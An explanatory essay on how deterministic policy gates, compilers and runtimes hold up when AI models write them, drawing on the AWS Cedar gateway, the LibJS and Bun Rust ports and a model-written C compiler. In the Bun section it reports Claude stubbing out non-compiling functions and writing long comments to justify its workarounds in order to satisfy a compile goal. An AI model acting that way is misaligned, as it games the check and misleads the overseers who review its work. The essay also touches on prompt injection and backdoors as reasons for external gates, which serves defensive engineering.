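# Whether deterministic execution stays trustworthy when AI writes the executor

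## What a deterministic executor guarantees and what it leaves to trust

An executor is software that carries out instructions or decides whether they may run, such as a compiler, interpreter, sandbox or policy engine (a program that checks requests against rules). It is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input and starting state. AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools, are not deterministic. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) traces the variation to random sampling in the model's output, outside services whose state changes between runs, and noise in the computing environment.

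Developers who let AI agents move money or change records often have the model propose actions and use ordinary deterministic code, the executor, to carry them out or reject them. They do this because the code applies the same rules however erratic the model's proposals are. But models now write much of the ordinary code too, so it matters how much of the protection came from determinism and how much from trust in whoever wrote the executor.

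### A model proposes and deterministic code decides

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells one such system as part of Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway between the agent and the tools it can call, such as one that issues refunds. The gateway blocks every call by default. Administrators then write rules in Cedar, a small language for access rules, to permit certain calls under certain conditions. A rule that forbids a call always overrides a rule that permits it, and the order of the rules makes no difference, so identical requests get identical decisions. The service left its trial phase in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

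AWS argues for the design on the grounds that a model can act on the outside world only through another program that calls tools for it, which makes that program the natural place for a control. The model is a poor place for one because it may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or a tool's response (a prompt injection). Among the alternatives AWS considers, fixed workflows give up the flexibility that made an agent attractive, and people who must approve every step grow tired and approve steps without checking them properly. Checks inside each tool's code are more robust than prompts, but auditors struggle to follow them across many tools.

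Developers can also write the rule into the model's instructions. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this a "Pretty Please" request and advises against it wherever a hard mechanism is available. Another option is to have a second model judge each call. *NOMOS* (2026) compared such a judge with a deterministic gate and found no significant difference in how many tasks the agent completed, though the judge required 347 model calls and the gate required none. When a local model was the judge, the share of tasks the agent completed in all five attempts was 16 percentage points lower than with the gate.

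*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) gives the most formal statement of the idea. In its scheme, the model picks an action from a finite list and fills in the parameters. A deterministic function, σ, takes the action, the parameters and the context (who is asking, in which session, with what data) and returns "allow" or "deny". If it returns "allow", a trusted adapter turns the action into a real tool call. The paper's theorem is that if σ is "correctly implemented", no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that is off the list or that σ denies.

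This guarantee is close to true by definition, and it is useful for that reason, because it depends only on the condition and not on the model's behaviour. Bhattarai and Vu also note that the gate will not stop a user who has permission to send email from sending a harmful one.

### A payment gate that is wrong every time

Suppose a gate must refuse any payment above $1,000. Its author wrote the limit as 100,000, assuming that amounts arrive in cents, but they arrive in dollars. When an agent asks to pay $40,000, the gate compares 40,000 with 100,000 and approves the payment. Because the gate is deterministic, it will approve the same request every time.

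An engineer can also replay the mistake. Mudasiru built a tool that records all traffic between an agent and the outside world and plays it back without network access. It reproduced the recorded runs with perfect fidelity over 250 replays. A tool like this would help an investigator find the faulty gate's confusion over units, since the same approval would appear each time, but it would not recover the $40,000.

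Suppose another version has the right limit but skips the check for one account number. If somebody added that exception to profit from it, it is a backdoor, meaning behaviour deliberately hidden in software that serves an attacker when a certain condition is met. If a developer added it for a test and forgot it, it is an ordinary bug with the same effect. A test payment of $1,001 would reveal the units mistake, but it would reveal the exception only if the tester happened to use the exempt account. With 16-digit account numbers, someone trying a million a second would need about 300 years to try them all. Someone reading the code could find the exception in a minute, provided it is in the code that people read.

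Programmers write source code, which is text that people can read. A compiler translates it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the computer runs. These terms help distinguish four properties that people often conflate when they call software "deterministic" and mean "safe".

Determinism, a reproducible build, correctness and the absence of backdoors are four separate properties, and each can fail while the other three hold. A program is deterministic if the same input and starting state always produce the same output. Its build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it from the same source, tools and settings gets a bit-for-bit identical binary. The program is correct if it meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must do, which in this example is "refuse every payment above $1,000".

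| Version of the gate | Deterministic | Reproducible build | Meets the specification | Free of backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes dollars for cents | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Exempts one account on purpose | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sound code, but each build stamps the time into the binary | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Enforces the limit, but leaks customer data when a payment carries a certain note | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
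| Enforces the limit, and picks at random between two banks for approved payments | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gate that leaks data shows that correctness doesn't cover everything. It meets its specification because the specification addresses only the limit. A stricter specification could forbid the leak, but someone would have to anticipate it first.

Determinism alone guarantees little, as published gates show. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a gate is a pure function of the tool's name, its arguments and the state of the database, with no model involved. If the gate crashes, the system records the error and lets the call proceed, so that faults in the gate do not block legitimate work. That choice is defensible for a benchmark, but a payment gate built the same way would always let through a payment whose amount it could not parse.

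What a deterministic rule guarantees also depends on where its inputs come from. An O'Reilly article describes an executor for a trading agent that treats the agent's output as a claim and never as an instruction. In its main example, a misread decimal separator turns 15.500 units of the cryptocurrency ether into 15,500. A hard limit of $50,000 stops the resulting order of about $40 million, whatever reasoning the agent attached to it. The rules also require a confidence score of at least 0.85, but the agent supplies that score itself. The comparison is deterministic, yet an agent that is confidently wrong will pass it. AWS distinguishes inputs by source in its own example, where the customer's status comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, while the order quantity comes from the model. A rule can cap that quantity but cannot verify that it is what the customer asked for.

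### From specification to running program

A system's trusted computing base is all the parts that must work correctly for its security guarantees to hold. Bhattarai and Vu list five for their design: the parser that reads proposed actions, the policy engine, the component that labels data and checks where it flows, the adapters that call the tools, and the audit log. They want these parts to be small and to contain no language model.

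The list is good but incomplete. A policy engine is a binary, so the trusted computing base also includes the compiler that produced it and the runtime, the software that handles things like memory and files while the program runs. The ban on language models inside the gate applies only while the gate is running, so a gate can fully comply even if a model wrote all of its code.

The whole path for the payment gate looks like this:

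1. People turn what they want into a specification. They can leave out a case: "refuse every payment above $1,000" allows fifty payments of $999 in an hour. Even careful authors leave small gaps. One of AWS's sample rules permits refunds of less than $500, and the accompanying text explains that requests over $500 will always fail, which leaves a reader to work out what happens at exactly $500 (the rule refuses it). The main check here is review by people who know the business, with some help from software that looks for contradictions.

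2. A programmer or a model turns the specification into source code. The units mistake and the exempt account both enter at this point. Reviewers can read the code. Testers can try chosen cases, or use fuzzing, which means running the software on very many generated inputs to find failures. Only a formal proof that the code meets its specification covers every input at once.

3. A compiler turns the source code into a binary. It may contain a bug and silently produce a program that behaves differently from what the source means, which is a miscompilation. It may also carry a backdoor and insert the exempt account into a gate whose source is clean; in a trusting-trust attack, such a backdoor reinserts itself even when someone rebuilds the compiler from clean source. Differential testing, which gives two implementations the same input and looks for differences in their output, can expose miscompilations.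 Against the backdoor there is diverse double-compiling: rebuilding the compiler by way of a second, independent one and comparing the result with the original binary.

4. Somebody delivers the binary to the machine that will run it. An intruder on the build server or the download site could swap the file. If the build is reproducible, outsiders can repeat it and compare the results bit for bit. They will also reproduce the units mistake, bit for bit.

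5. The binary runs on top of a runtime, an operating system and a processor. A memory error in the runtime could overwrite the stored limit while the gate's own code stays flawless. Fuzzing and differential testing apply to runtimes as well, and Bhattarai and Vu recommend languages that rule out common memory errors.

6. The decision becomes an action. An agent that holds its own bank credentials can go round the gate. The account balance may change between the decision and the payment, or a lost connection may lead to a second payment. The design in the O'Reilly article keeps the credentials inside the executor, compares the current state with the earlier snapshot just before acting, and gives each action an identifier so that a retry shows up as a duplicate.

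Most of these checks are programs with their own source code, compilers and runtimes. These ultimately depend on the bootstrap seed, the binary code that must already exist before anyone can build everything else from source.

### When a model writes the gate

None of these links is new, since human programmers have confused units and hidden exceptions for decades, but AI now writes much of the code at some companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. By October the figure was 90%, according to *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), LeMagIT's coverage of Anthropic's stock-market filing. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) puts AI's share of Google's new code at 75% in April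 2026, subject to engineers' approval and up from 50% the previous fall. These company-wide figures do not separate executors from other code, but models have written code for executors too, including the JavaScript engine LibJS and the JavaScript runtime Bun.

Policy gates are especially tempting to hand over to AI. In *NOMOS*, a hosted model turned a written policy into 15 rules for $1.02, work that would otherwise have taken an engineer's time. A check at loading dropped one rule, and the gate enforced the other 14.

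When a model writes the gate meant to limit its errors, the gate may repeat them. In the units mistake described earlier, an agent means to refund $400, treats the field as cents, and writes 40,000. A gate whose author knew that the field holds dollars would reject the refund. But if the same model wrote the gate and made the same assumption, the gate compares 40,000 with a limit of 100,000 and approves a $40,000 refund.

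As a hypothetical example, suppose the agent requests an excessive payment once in 100 times, and the gate misses an excessive sum once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, a bad payment gets through once in 10,000 requests. If the same misreading causes both failures, the gate misses nearly all the bad requests, and the rate rises towards one in 100. Any protection from stacking two layers depends on their failures being independent.

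A single human team might also write both sides and misread the field both times. The usual remedy is to have something with a different origin do the checking, and it applies to AI as well. AWS's system does this in part. Administrators can describe a rule in plain language, and a model drafts the Cedar policy. A validator then confirms that the tools and parameters exist, and Cedar Analysis, which turns policies into mathematical formulas, looks for policies that allow everything, allow nothing or contain impossible conditions. One of AWS's examples permits refunds only to customers who are both "Gold" and "Platinum", a confusion of "and" with "or" that AWS says both humans and AI systems make. AWS reports that the procedure significantly improves the drafts but gives no figure.

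Those checks would not catch a limit of 100,000 where 1,000 was meant, because the rule is consistent and still allows some payments and refuses others. Cedar Analysis can also compare two versions of a policy and report that the new one is more permissive, which would catch the error if an earlier version had the right limit. Catching the error therefore requires someone other than the drafting model to have already stated the right limit.

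The cheaper option is to have another copy of the model review the code. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective test, the company found that this reviewer would have flagged about one in three of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic presents these bugs as mistakes that its engineers had missed in their own code. The test therefore measures how well the model checks human work, and the catch rate could well be lower where Claude also wrote the code and the reviewer is prone to the same misreading.

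## JavaScript software translated by models: LibJS and Bun

A project that lets a model write its executor needs a stronger check than review by another copy of the model. When a model translates an existing program into another programming language, the original can serve as a reference. Developers can run both programs on the same input and look for an explanation of any difference in the results.

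In 2026, two open-source projects used AI models to translate executors that people had written and used for years. LibJS is the JavaScript engine of Ladybird, a new web browser, and Bun is a runtime that lets developers run JavaScript outside a browser. Both moved to Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. The original code served as a reference for checking each translation, but it allowed very different checks in the two projects. Both have since abandoned the original code.

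### LibJS and the byte-for-byte comparison

A JavaScript engine's front end splits a script's text into symbols, builds a tree of the program's structure, and turns the tree into bytecode, a compact list of instructions that an interpreter carries out. Ladybird's front end was in C++ until its founder, Kling, translated it to Rust with Claude Code and Codex, two coding agents (language models that write, run and change code over many steps). *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes the work as directed by a person throughout. Kling chose what to port, in what order, and what the Rust should look like, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. Afterwards he asked different models to look for mistakes. The port was about 25,000 lines and took two weeks. It would have taken him several months by hand.

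From the start, Kling required the Rust version's output to match the C++ version's byte for byte. To achieve this, he kept the Rust close to the original, down to how the C++ code assigned registers, the numbered slots where bytecode keeps its values. The two versions produced matching syntax trees and bytecode, and there were no regressions in the 52,898 tests of test262, the standard JavaScript conformance suite, or in the project's own 12,461 tests. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running in lockstep and compared their output for every script on every page. Ladybird (2026) made the Rust version the default in February, with one setting to switch back to C++ and another to run both and compare.

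This is an unusually strong check, and it works because the front end is deterministic. It turns text into bytes without using a clock or a network. If the bytes match, the same interpreter receives the same instructions, so the script will behave as it did before. Any web page can serve as a test without anyone working out the right answer in advance, because the C++ version is the test oracle (a means of automatically checking whether an output is right).

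The comparison still covers only the scripts that somebody ran, and ordinary pages rarely contain the odd constructions that an attacker would write on purpose. Two programs can also match and both be wrong. In the same month as the port, Ladybird fixed a scoping error in function declarations that had kept Tumblr's feed from loading. A faithful translation would reproduce an error like that, and the comparison would still pass.

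In March the team deleted the old front end, about 20,000 lines of C++ (Ladybird, 2026). Kling had announced the port on February 23, so the two versions ran side by side in public for five weeks at most. The team had good reasons to stop. It could now simplify the build and remove code that existed only to keep the two versions compatible, and any later improvement to the bytecode would have broken the exact match anyway. The team also moved parsing onto background threads, which it found straightforward because the parser is in safe Rust.

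From then on, only a test that someone had written or a page that visibly broke could reveal an error in the Rust front end. Other browsers can supply some of the tests. When Ladybird replaced its engine for regular expressions (text-search patterns) with a new one in Rust that March, it imported the test suites of V8 and WebKit, the projects behind Chrome's and Safari's engines. The old C++ front end survives in the project's history, but it will fall behind as JavaScript gains features. Ladybird's first alpha release, which Simon Willison (2026) wrote about on November 23, came about eight months after the deletion, so its users never had the protection of the lockstep check.

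### Bun and a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a much larger program. It combines a JavaScript runtime with a package manager, a test runner and a bundler, which packs a project's files together. Its command-line tool gets over 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic had already built Claude Code on Bun when it bought the company behind it in December 2025. The main account of the rewrite is *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Bun's creator, Sumner (2026). He discloses that he and the Bun team work at Anthropic and that he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5. Most of the figures below therefore come from Anthropic employees reporting on their own company's model.

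The team translated Bun to Rust because memory errors kept occurring. Bun's original language, Zig, requires programmers to free memory themselves, while the JavaScript engine inside Bun frees its own memory automatically. Where the two interacted, Bun sometimes used memory after freeing it, freed it twice, or never freed it. In ordinary Rust, the compiler rejects the first two mistakes and inserts most of the code that frees memory.

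Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner thought a manual rewrite would take three engineers about a year, doing nothing else, and says the team would never have attempted it. He began the port on May 3 as a trial of the new model. On May 5, according to heise's *AI Porting*, he called a long online discussion of it an overreaction and said there was a "very high" chance that all the code would be thrown away. He merged it on May 14.

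Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to which Rust patterns should replace which Zig patterns. Agents then went through every data structure and proposed how long each piece of memory had to stay valid. After a trial on three files, he set the same loop running on all 1,448:

1. One instance of Claude, the implementer, translated a file.
2. Two other instances reviewed the translation and looked for ways in which it was wrong.
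3. Another instance applied the corrections.

At the peak, about 64 instances were working, 16 in each of four copies of the code. They produced up to 1,300 lines a minute, though Sumner says "absolutely none of it worked yet". Once the instances had untangled the dependencies between the parts of the program, the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which they worked through as a queue. They then fixed crashes in Bun's basic commands, and finally the failing tests. Two days after the first full run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. The merged change added 1,009,272 lines. The work cost around $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges its customers.

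Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the output and correcting the process. About two minutes into the full run, Claude instances began to disrupt one another's work with version-control commands that shelve or discard changes, so he banned those commands. A later problem is more relevant to trust. Told to get everything to compile, Claude replaced some functions that would not compile with stubs, which are empty stand-ins that do compile, and wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

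### Claude reviews Claude

Each reviewer saw only the changed lines, without the implementer's reasoning, and was told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner compares this with human teams, where someone else should judge the code because its author wants to merge it.

The arrangement caught real bugs. In one case, the translated code called a library to close a pipe, a channel between two programs. The library closes the pipe a moment later and then frees its memory, but Rust would already have freed that memory automatically at the end of the block. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it a second time. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer noticed the conflict, and the fix was to stop Rust from freeing that memory.

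Sumner shows three catches of this kind and says there were many more, but he does not report how often the reviewers missed something or raised a false alarm. A reviewer with a fresh context does not inherit the implementer's train of thought, but if it is a copy of the same model, it still shares that model's misreadings. Kling partly guarded against this at LibJS by using different models for review.

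Bun's test suite was the more independent standard, because it existed before the port. The team had written it in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript that Bun runs, so the same tests ran unchanged on the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, the suite made about 1.39 million checks across 60,624 tests. Sumner says that the port skipped or deleted none of the tests, and that he confirmed by hand that they were running.

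Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, writes that repeating the exercise requires, among other things, such a test suite, a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, and a willingness to spend heavily on tokens without knowing how well the work will go. The issue also quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who called the price "an incredible deal" and thought the model worked best on focused tasks with a clear measure of success. The 1.39 million checks gave this translation a very clear measure.

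Still, Bun's tests were a weaker check than LibJS's byte-for-byte comparison of the entire output, because a test covers only what its author thought to check. Much of Bun deals with network connections, files and timers, whose results vary between runs, so nobody could have compared the whole program that way. Its parsers and bundler are closer to the LibJS front end and would have suited such a comparison better, but Sumner describes only tests and review.

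### Nineteen regressions

By July 8 the team had found 19 bugs in the Rust version that the Zig version didn't have, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

The clearest example involves an assertion, a line that stops the program if a condition the programmer expects to be true is false. Bun's development server keeps a graph of files so that it can reload a page when a developer edits one of them. One line of Zig added a file to this graph inside an assertion that checked whether the file had landed at the expected position. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always evaluates its argument. The port used Rust's `debug_assert!`, which checks the expression in the debug builds that developers use for testing. In the release builds that users get, the compiler removes the whole expression, which here included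 the step that added the file.

| Build | Zig's `assert` | Rust's `debug_assert!` |
|---|---|---|
| Debug | Adds the file, checks its position | Adds the file, checks its position |
| Release | Adds the file | Does nothing |

As a result, reloading failed for some projects that used React, a popular library for building web pages. The mistake got past the compiler, the reviewers and the test suite. A reviewer who compares the two lines word by word will find that they match, and a test on a debug build will pass.

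Another regression came from an unfinished piece of the port. Bun stores long file names in blocks, and the Zig version made room for 2,048 names in each block. The port used a placeholder of 64, with a comment that a later phase would supply the proper value. This cut the maximum from 8.4 million names to 270,272, and real projects reached that limit. The lower limit also exposed an old off-by-one error that the agents had copied from the Zig. Rust's stricter checks stopped the program with an error, whereas the Zig builds for macOS and Linux, which left out such checks, would have written past the end of the list.

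The remaining two bugs Sumner explains are smaller. One crashed Bun on certain text with an odd number of bytes, where the Zig code had ignored the last byte. The other made an update menu print the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr".

### Undefined behaviour and 13,000 unsafe blocks

Critics of the port focused on memory safety, which had been the reason for doing it. Undefined behaviour is what results when a program does something the language's rules don't define, such as reading memory it has already freed. The program may crash, corrupt data or appear to work. Rust rules this out in ordinary "safe" code. Programmers who need to step outside the rules, for instance to call a C library, mark the code `unsafe` and take responsibility for its safety themselves.

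The promise holds only if the unsafe parts are sound. Miri is a tool that runs Rust code and detects undefined behaviour. Its documentation calls code sound if it never causes undefined behaviour, whatever safe code calls it. According to the critical blog post *slopcoding at 90k github stars*, somebody filed, within a day of the merge, a short example that failed Miri's checks. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* explains that the example creates a `PathString`, a type that Bun uses for file paths, from a block of bytes, frees the bytes, and then reads the `PathString`'s contents. This returns a reference to freed memory. The compiler accepts the code because an unsafe block inside a function that the example calls hides the connection between the `PathString` and the bytes.

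A second report, describing a different pattern, followed the same day. *slopcoding* traces both patterns to the port copying habits that are acceptable in Zig but unsound in Rust. According to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), the proposed fix for the first was to mark the function as unsafe, which makes every caller responsible for using it properly.

The example shows that safe code could misuse the function, but not that Bun's code ever did, and developers noted that the problem appeared only under specific patterns of use. The difference between possible and actual misuse matters less here than it might for code that people maintain slowly and by hand. Sumner wanted Rust because compiler errors give quick feedback on new code, but agents that later call a function wrongly labelled safe get no such feedback when they misuse it.

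Bun (2026) published its own audit of the port on May 21, a week after the merge, and labelled the audit as AI-generated. It counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code, while some 4,000 would have to stay unsafe. The plan would first repair the safe functions that were unsound, which would not lower the count. For the main patterns, two classifiers judged each block independently, and an adjudicator settled their disagreements by reading the code. The audit warns that its numbers are less reliable where agreement was low. It also includes the counting command and the raw data, so outsiders can repeat at least the count.

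In July, Sumner still counted about 13,000 uses of the `unsafe` keyword, covering roughly 27,000 of 780,000 lines. He reported that 78% of the blocks were a single line, either a pointer from C++ code or a call into a C library. *slopcoding* compares Bun with Deno, another JavaScript runtime with a large Rust codebase, and finds about twice as many unsafe blocks per line in Bun. The audit attributes part of such differences to layout, since the code that connects Deno to its C++ engine is in a separate project and much of Deno's runtime is written in TypeScript.

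People write unsound code too. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reports that Microsoft researchers found memory-safety bugs in Rust's own core and standard libraries, including cases where safe code could trigger undefined behaviour. The old Bun was half a million lines of Zig, which has no `unsafe` keyword, so a memory error could have been almost anywhere in it. In the new version, reviewers can start with the code marked `unsafe`, although 13,000 marks is an embarrassing number.

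### Old bugs repaired

Sumner weighs the 19 regressions against 128 bugs that the Rust version fixed, all of which he could reproduce in version 1.3.14, the last version in Zig. The fixed bugs range from crashes to help text in the wrong colour. The two totals are hard to compare because the team had years to learn about the old bugs and two months to learn about the new ones.

The memory measurements are better evidence. In one test, Bun bundled the same project 2,000 times in a single process. The Zig version leaked about 3 MB each time and ended at 6,745 MB, while the Rust version levelled off at 609 MB. The team had tried to fix the leak in Zig but did not merge the fix, partly because Zig has no automatic clean-up and nobody could be confident the manual clean-up was right.

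Prisma, a database company that runs customers' programs on Bun, tested both versions on two problems of its own. One was a memory leak. The other was a connection pool that still counted dead database connections as live after a machine had been paused and resumed, so new queries waited forever. A Prisma engineer told Sumner that the Rust version handled these failures "perfectly". Prisma is an outside user, but it was also launching a product on the new version.

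Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, disputes the diagnosis in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* and attributes the trouble mainly to the quality of Bun's code. Kelley has a stake in this, because Bun was one of the best-known programs written in Zig and had been donating $60,000 a year to Zig's foundation. Sumner does not blame Zig either, and says other Zig projects did not have Bun's bugs. Even if Kelley is right, a translation that moves clean-up work from the programmer to the compiler could still help a team that kept making mistakes in it.

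After the merge, the team added continuous fuzzing of Bun's parsers, which ran them 100 billion times and led to around 15 fixes. Claude writes these fixes and people review them. The code also went through 11 rounds of security review by Claude Code Security, another Anthropic product. Sumner says the team addressed the findings but does not say how many there were or how serious they were. Models from one company wrote the port, reviewed it, and checked it for security flaws, while the fuzzer and the old test suite provided evidence that did not depend on a model's judgement.

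### Releases since July and the end of the Zig version

The stable Rust version, Bun 1.4, came out on August 20, 2026, six weeks after the date Sumner had announced in June. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, a complaint by Piirainen, a long-time user, lists the promises made in between. Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026) report in *Bun 1.4* that the release fixed over 2,900 issues since version 1.3 and passed 1,517 more tests from Node.js, the older runtime that Bun aims to replace. They also report that Claude Code now uses less than half as much processor time, but they credit this to changes in memory management and garbage collection, so it is little evidence about the translation itself.

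Updates have followed quickly. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026), published on October 10, lists 166 fixed issues and a new type checker ported from an existing program. By October 30 the hosting company Trigger.dev was offering version 1.4.4 to its customers. *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026) says this version includes the fixes from Bun's October security advisories, among them an updated decoder for the Brotli compression format and the removal of a compromised root certificate, one of the files programs use to recognise genuine websites.

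Neither of those two suggests a fault in the translation. The Hacker News' *Brotli Decoder Flaw Behind Node.js RCE Also Affects Bun* (2026) reports that the Brotli flaw also affected Node.js, several Python packages and the network proxy Envoy, because they all use the same decoder from Google. Researchers showed that an attacker could use the flaw to run code on one build of Node.js. The trusted computing base for anyone who relies on Bun as an executor therefore includes libraries that neither Claude nor the Bun team wrote.

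The Zig version of Bun is no longer a usable reference. Version 1.3.14 was the last release in Zig, and a second change, proposed after the merge, would remove more than 600,000 lines of Zig, according to daily.dev. Anyone can still download the old version and run it beside the new one, but it is now unclear what a difference between them means.

*【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese blog post by エンジニアノート, describes four breakages a developer found when moving two projects from Bun 1.3 to 1.4. One function was missing, and reading from a paused stream now returned one chunk of data instead of everything waiting. The post refers readers to Bun's published list of breaking changes. At the merge in May, such a difference would have counted as a regression. By November, a developer had to check the release notes to learn whether it was a mistake or intentional.

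New features also have no Zig original for reviewers to compare them with. Sumner checked the port partly by reading the Zig and Rust side by side, and the reviewing instances compared the two as well. There is now far more to review. Piirainen counted 15,800 commits in a month from Bun's automated account, against 790 from Sumner, and over 5,000 proposed changes waiting for a decision. Sumner said in August that most proposed changes now came from "Claude prompting Claude".

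### Claude Code runs on the runtime that Claude rewrote

Claude Code switched to the Rust version of Bun on June 17, two months before the stable release. Sumner says Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) independently checked the switch by searching the copy of Claude Code on his computer. He found the version number of a Bun release that was not yet official and the names of 563 Rust source files.

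Claude used Claude Code to rewrite Bun, and Claude Code now runs on the rewritten version. During the port, which finished in May, Claude Code still ran on the human-written Zig version. When an agent works on Bun through a current copy of Claude Code, its requests to read a file or start a test pass through software that an earlier Claude translated.

A defect that crashed Bun would also interrupt Claude Code, and its users would complain. It would be worse if a defect silently changed a file as the agent read or saved it, because the altered text could enter Bun's own source code and then its next release. Nobody has reported this happening, and such a change would have to get past Bun's tests, which also run on Bun.

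## A C compiler written by models and the errors that testing found

LibJS and Bun were translations, so their developers could check what the original code did. In February 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which models wrote an executor, a C compiler, from scratch. Most operating systems are written in C, and an error in a compiler can end up in every program it compiles.

### Sixteen agents and a Linux kernel

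*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on one codebase without internet access. A script restarted each agent whenever it finished a task. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file that kept the others from taking it, and deleted the file after merging its work. No agent was in charge of the others. Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests.

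The agents wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, using nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 in model fees. The compiler could build a bootable Linux 6.9 for three families of processor, as well as the database PostgreSQL, the video tool FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including the "torture" suite of GCC, the free compiler that people normally use to build Linux.

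Carlini also lists what the compiler could not do. On x86 processors, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for this phase must fit into 32 KB. The compiler's version took more than 60 KB, so it used GCC for that phase. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into machine code and join the pieces into one binary, were still buggy, and the demonstration used GCC's. It could not compile some projects. Even with all optimisations turned off, GCC produced more efficient programs. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked.

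Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, an outside review by an experienced compiler writer, calls the source surprisingly well organised and reports that the compiler coped with many rare features of C. The compiler also accepted programs that a C compiler must reject, such as ones that do arithmetic on a whole data structure or declare two things with the same name in the same place. The post attributes this to models learning from published code, which nearly always compiles and so contains few such errors.

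### GCC as the reference

Carlini writes that the tests had to be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". When a test suite had hundreds of separate tests, each agent could work on a different failure. Compiling the Linux kernel was harder because it is one giant task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes.

He solved this by using GCC as a test oracle. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the problem was not in the files that Claude's compiler had built. If it failed, the script recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again. Halving the number of suspect files each time would find one bad file among 1,000 in about ten builds. Each agent had a different selection of files, so the agents now found different bugs. Some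 pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and these needed a further search.

The method locates faults well, but it is a weaker check than the one Kling used for LibJS, which required identical bytecode. Two correct C compilers usually produce different machine code from the same source, so Carlini's script could only test whether the kernel worked. A miscompiled function that the kernel rarely calls would have passed.

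### How Csmith and YARPGen write programs

Soon after the release, an issue on the project's GitHub page reported that Claude's compiler had miscompiled 14 of 101 programs generated by the compiler fuzzer Csmith and 5 of 101 generated by another fuzzer, YARPGen. Regehr (2026), whose research group produced both tools, wrote that this "seemed pretty bad" and wanted to know how wrong the compiler was.

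*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a fuzzer that tests C compilers with randomly generated programs. Csmith builds each program piece by piece from C's grammar, because almost no random text would be valid C. At each point it picks a random construct that C allows there, such as an assignment or a loop, and fills it with variables and further random constructs. It keeps the new piece only if it passes a set of safety checks.

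These checks matter because the 1999 C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, such as a signed calculation whose result is too large for its type. Two correct compilers could produce different results for a program that does any of these things, so a difference would not be evidence of a bug.

Each program Csmith generates ends by printing a checksum, a single number calculated from the final values of the program's global variables. Csmith does not compute the correct checksum, so the tester compiles the program with several compilers, runs the results and compares their checksums. If one compiler's checksum differs from the rest, that compiler is probably wrong.

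Such a vote would fail if compilers made the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues note that an earlier experiment had found shared errors in independently written programs, but they never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a Csmith program. Their explanation is that most bugs occur in the stages that work on a compiler's internal form of the program, which differs a lot between compilers. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for at least one program.

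Csmith keeps its programs valid by surrounding much of their arithmetic with run-time checks, which can hide the patterns that a compiler's optimiser looks for. *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) describes a generator that avoids most of these checks by calculating every value as it writes the program. This is feasible because the programs have almost no loops. If a multiplication would overflow, YARPGen changes it to a division. The calculated values also determine what the finished program should print. YARPGen skews its random choices, for instance by filling a stretch of code with bitwise operations, to trigger optimisations that evenly random code would rarely reach.

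### Eleven fixes and a problem with minus eight

Regehr ran YARPGen and Claude's compiler in a loop. Whenever he found a miscompilation, he used a tool to shorten the program to a few lines. He then gave it to OpenAI's Codex, with GCC and LLVM (another production compiler) as references, and asked Codex to fix the bug and add a test. One of the shortened programs does little more than divide 3,357,492,005 by 3 and print the result.

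After 11 fixes, about 200,000 YARPGen programs ran overnight without a miscompilation. Regehr then ran about 200,000 Csmith programs, and the compiler compiled all of them correctly too. The Csmith run is better evidence that the repairs were general, because Codex had worked only from YARPGen's programs.

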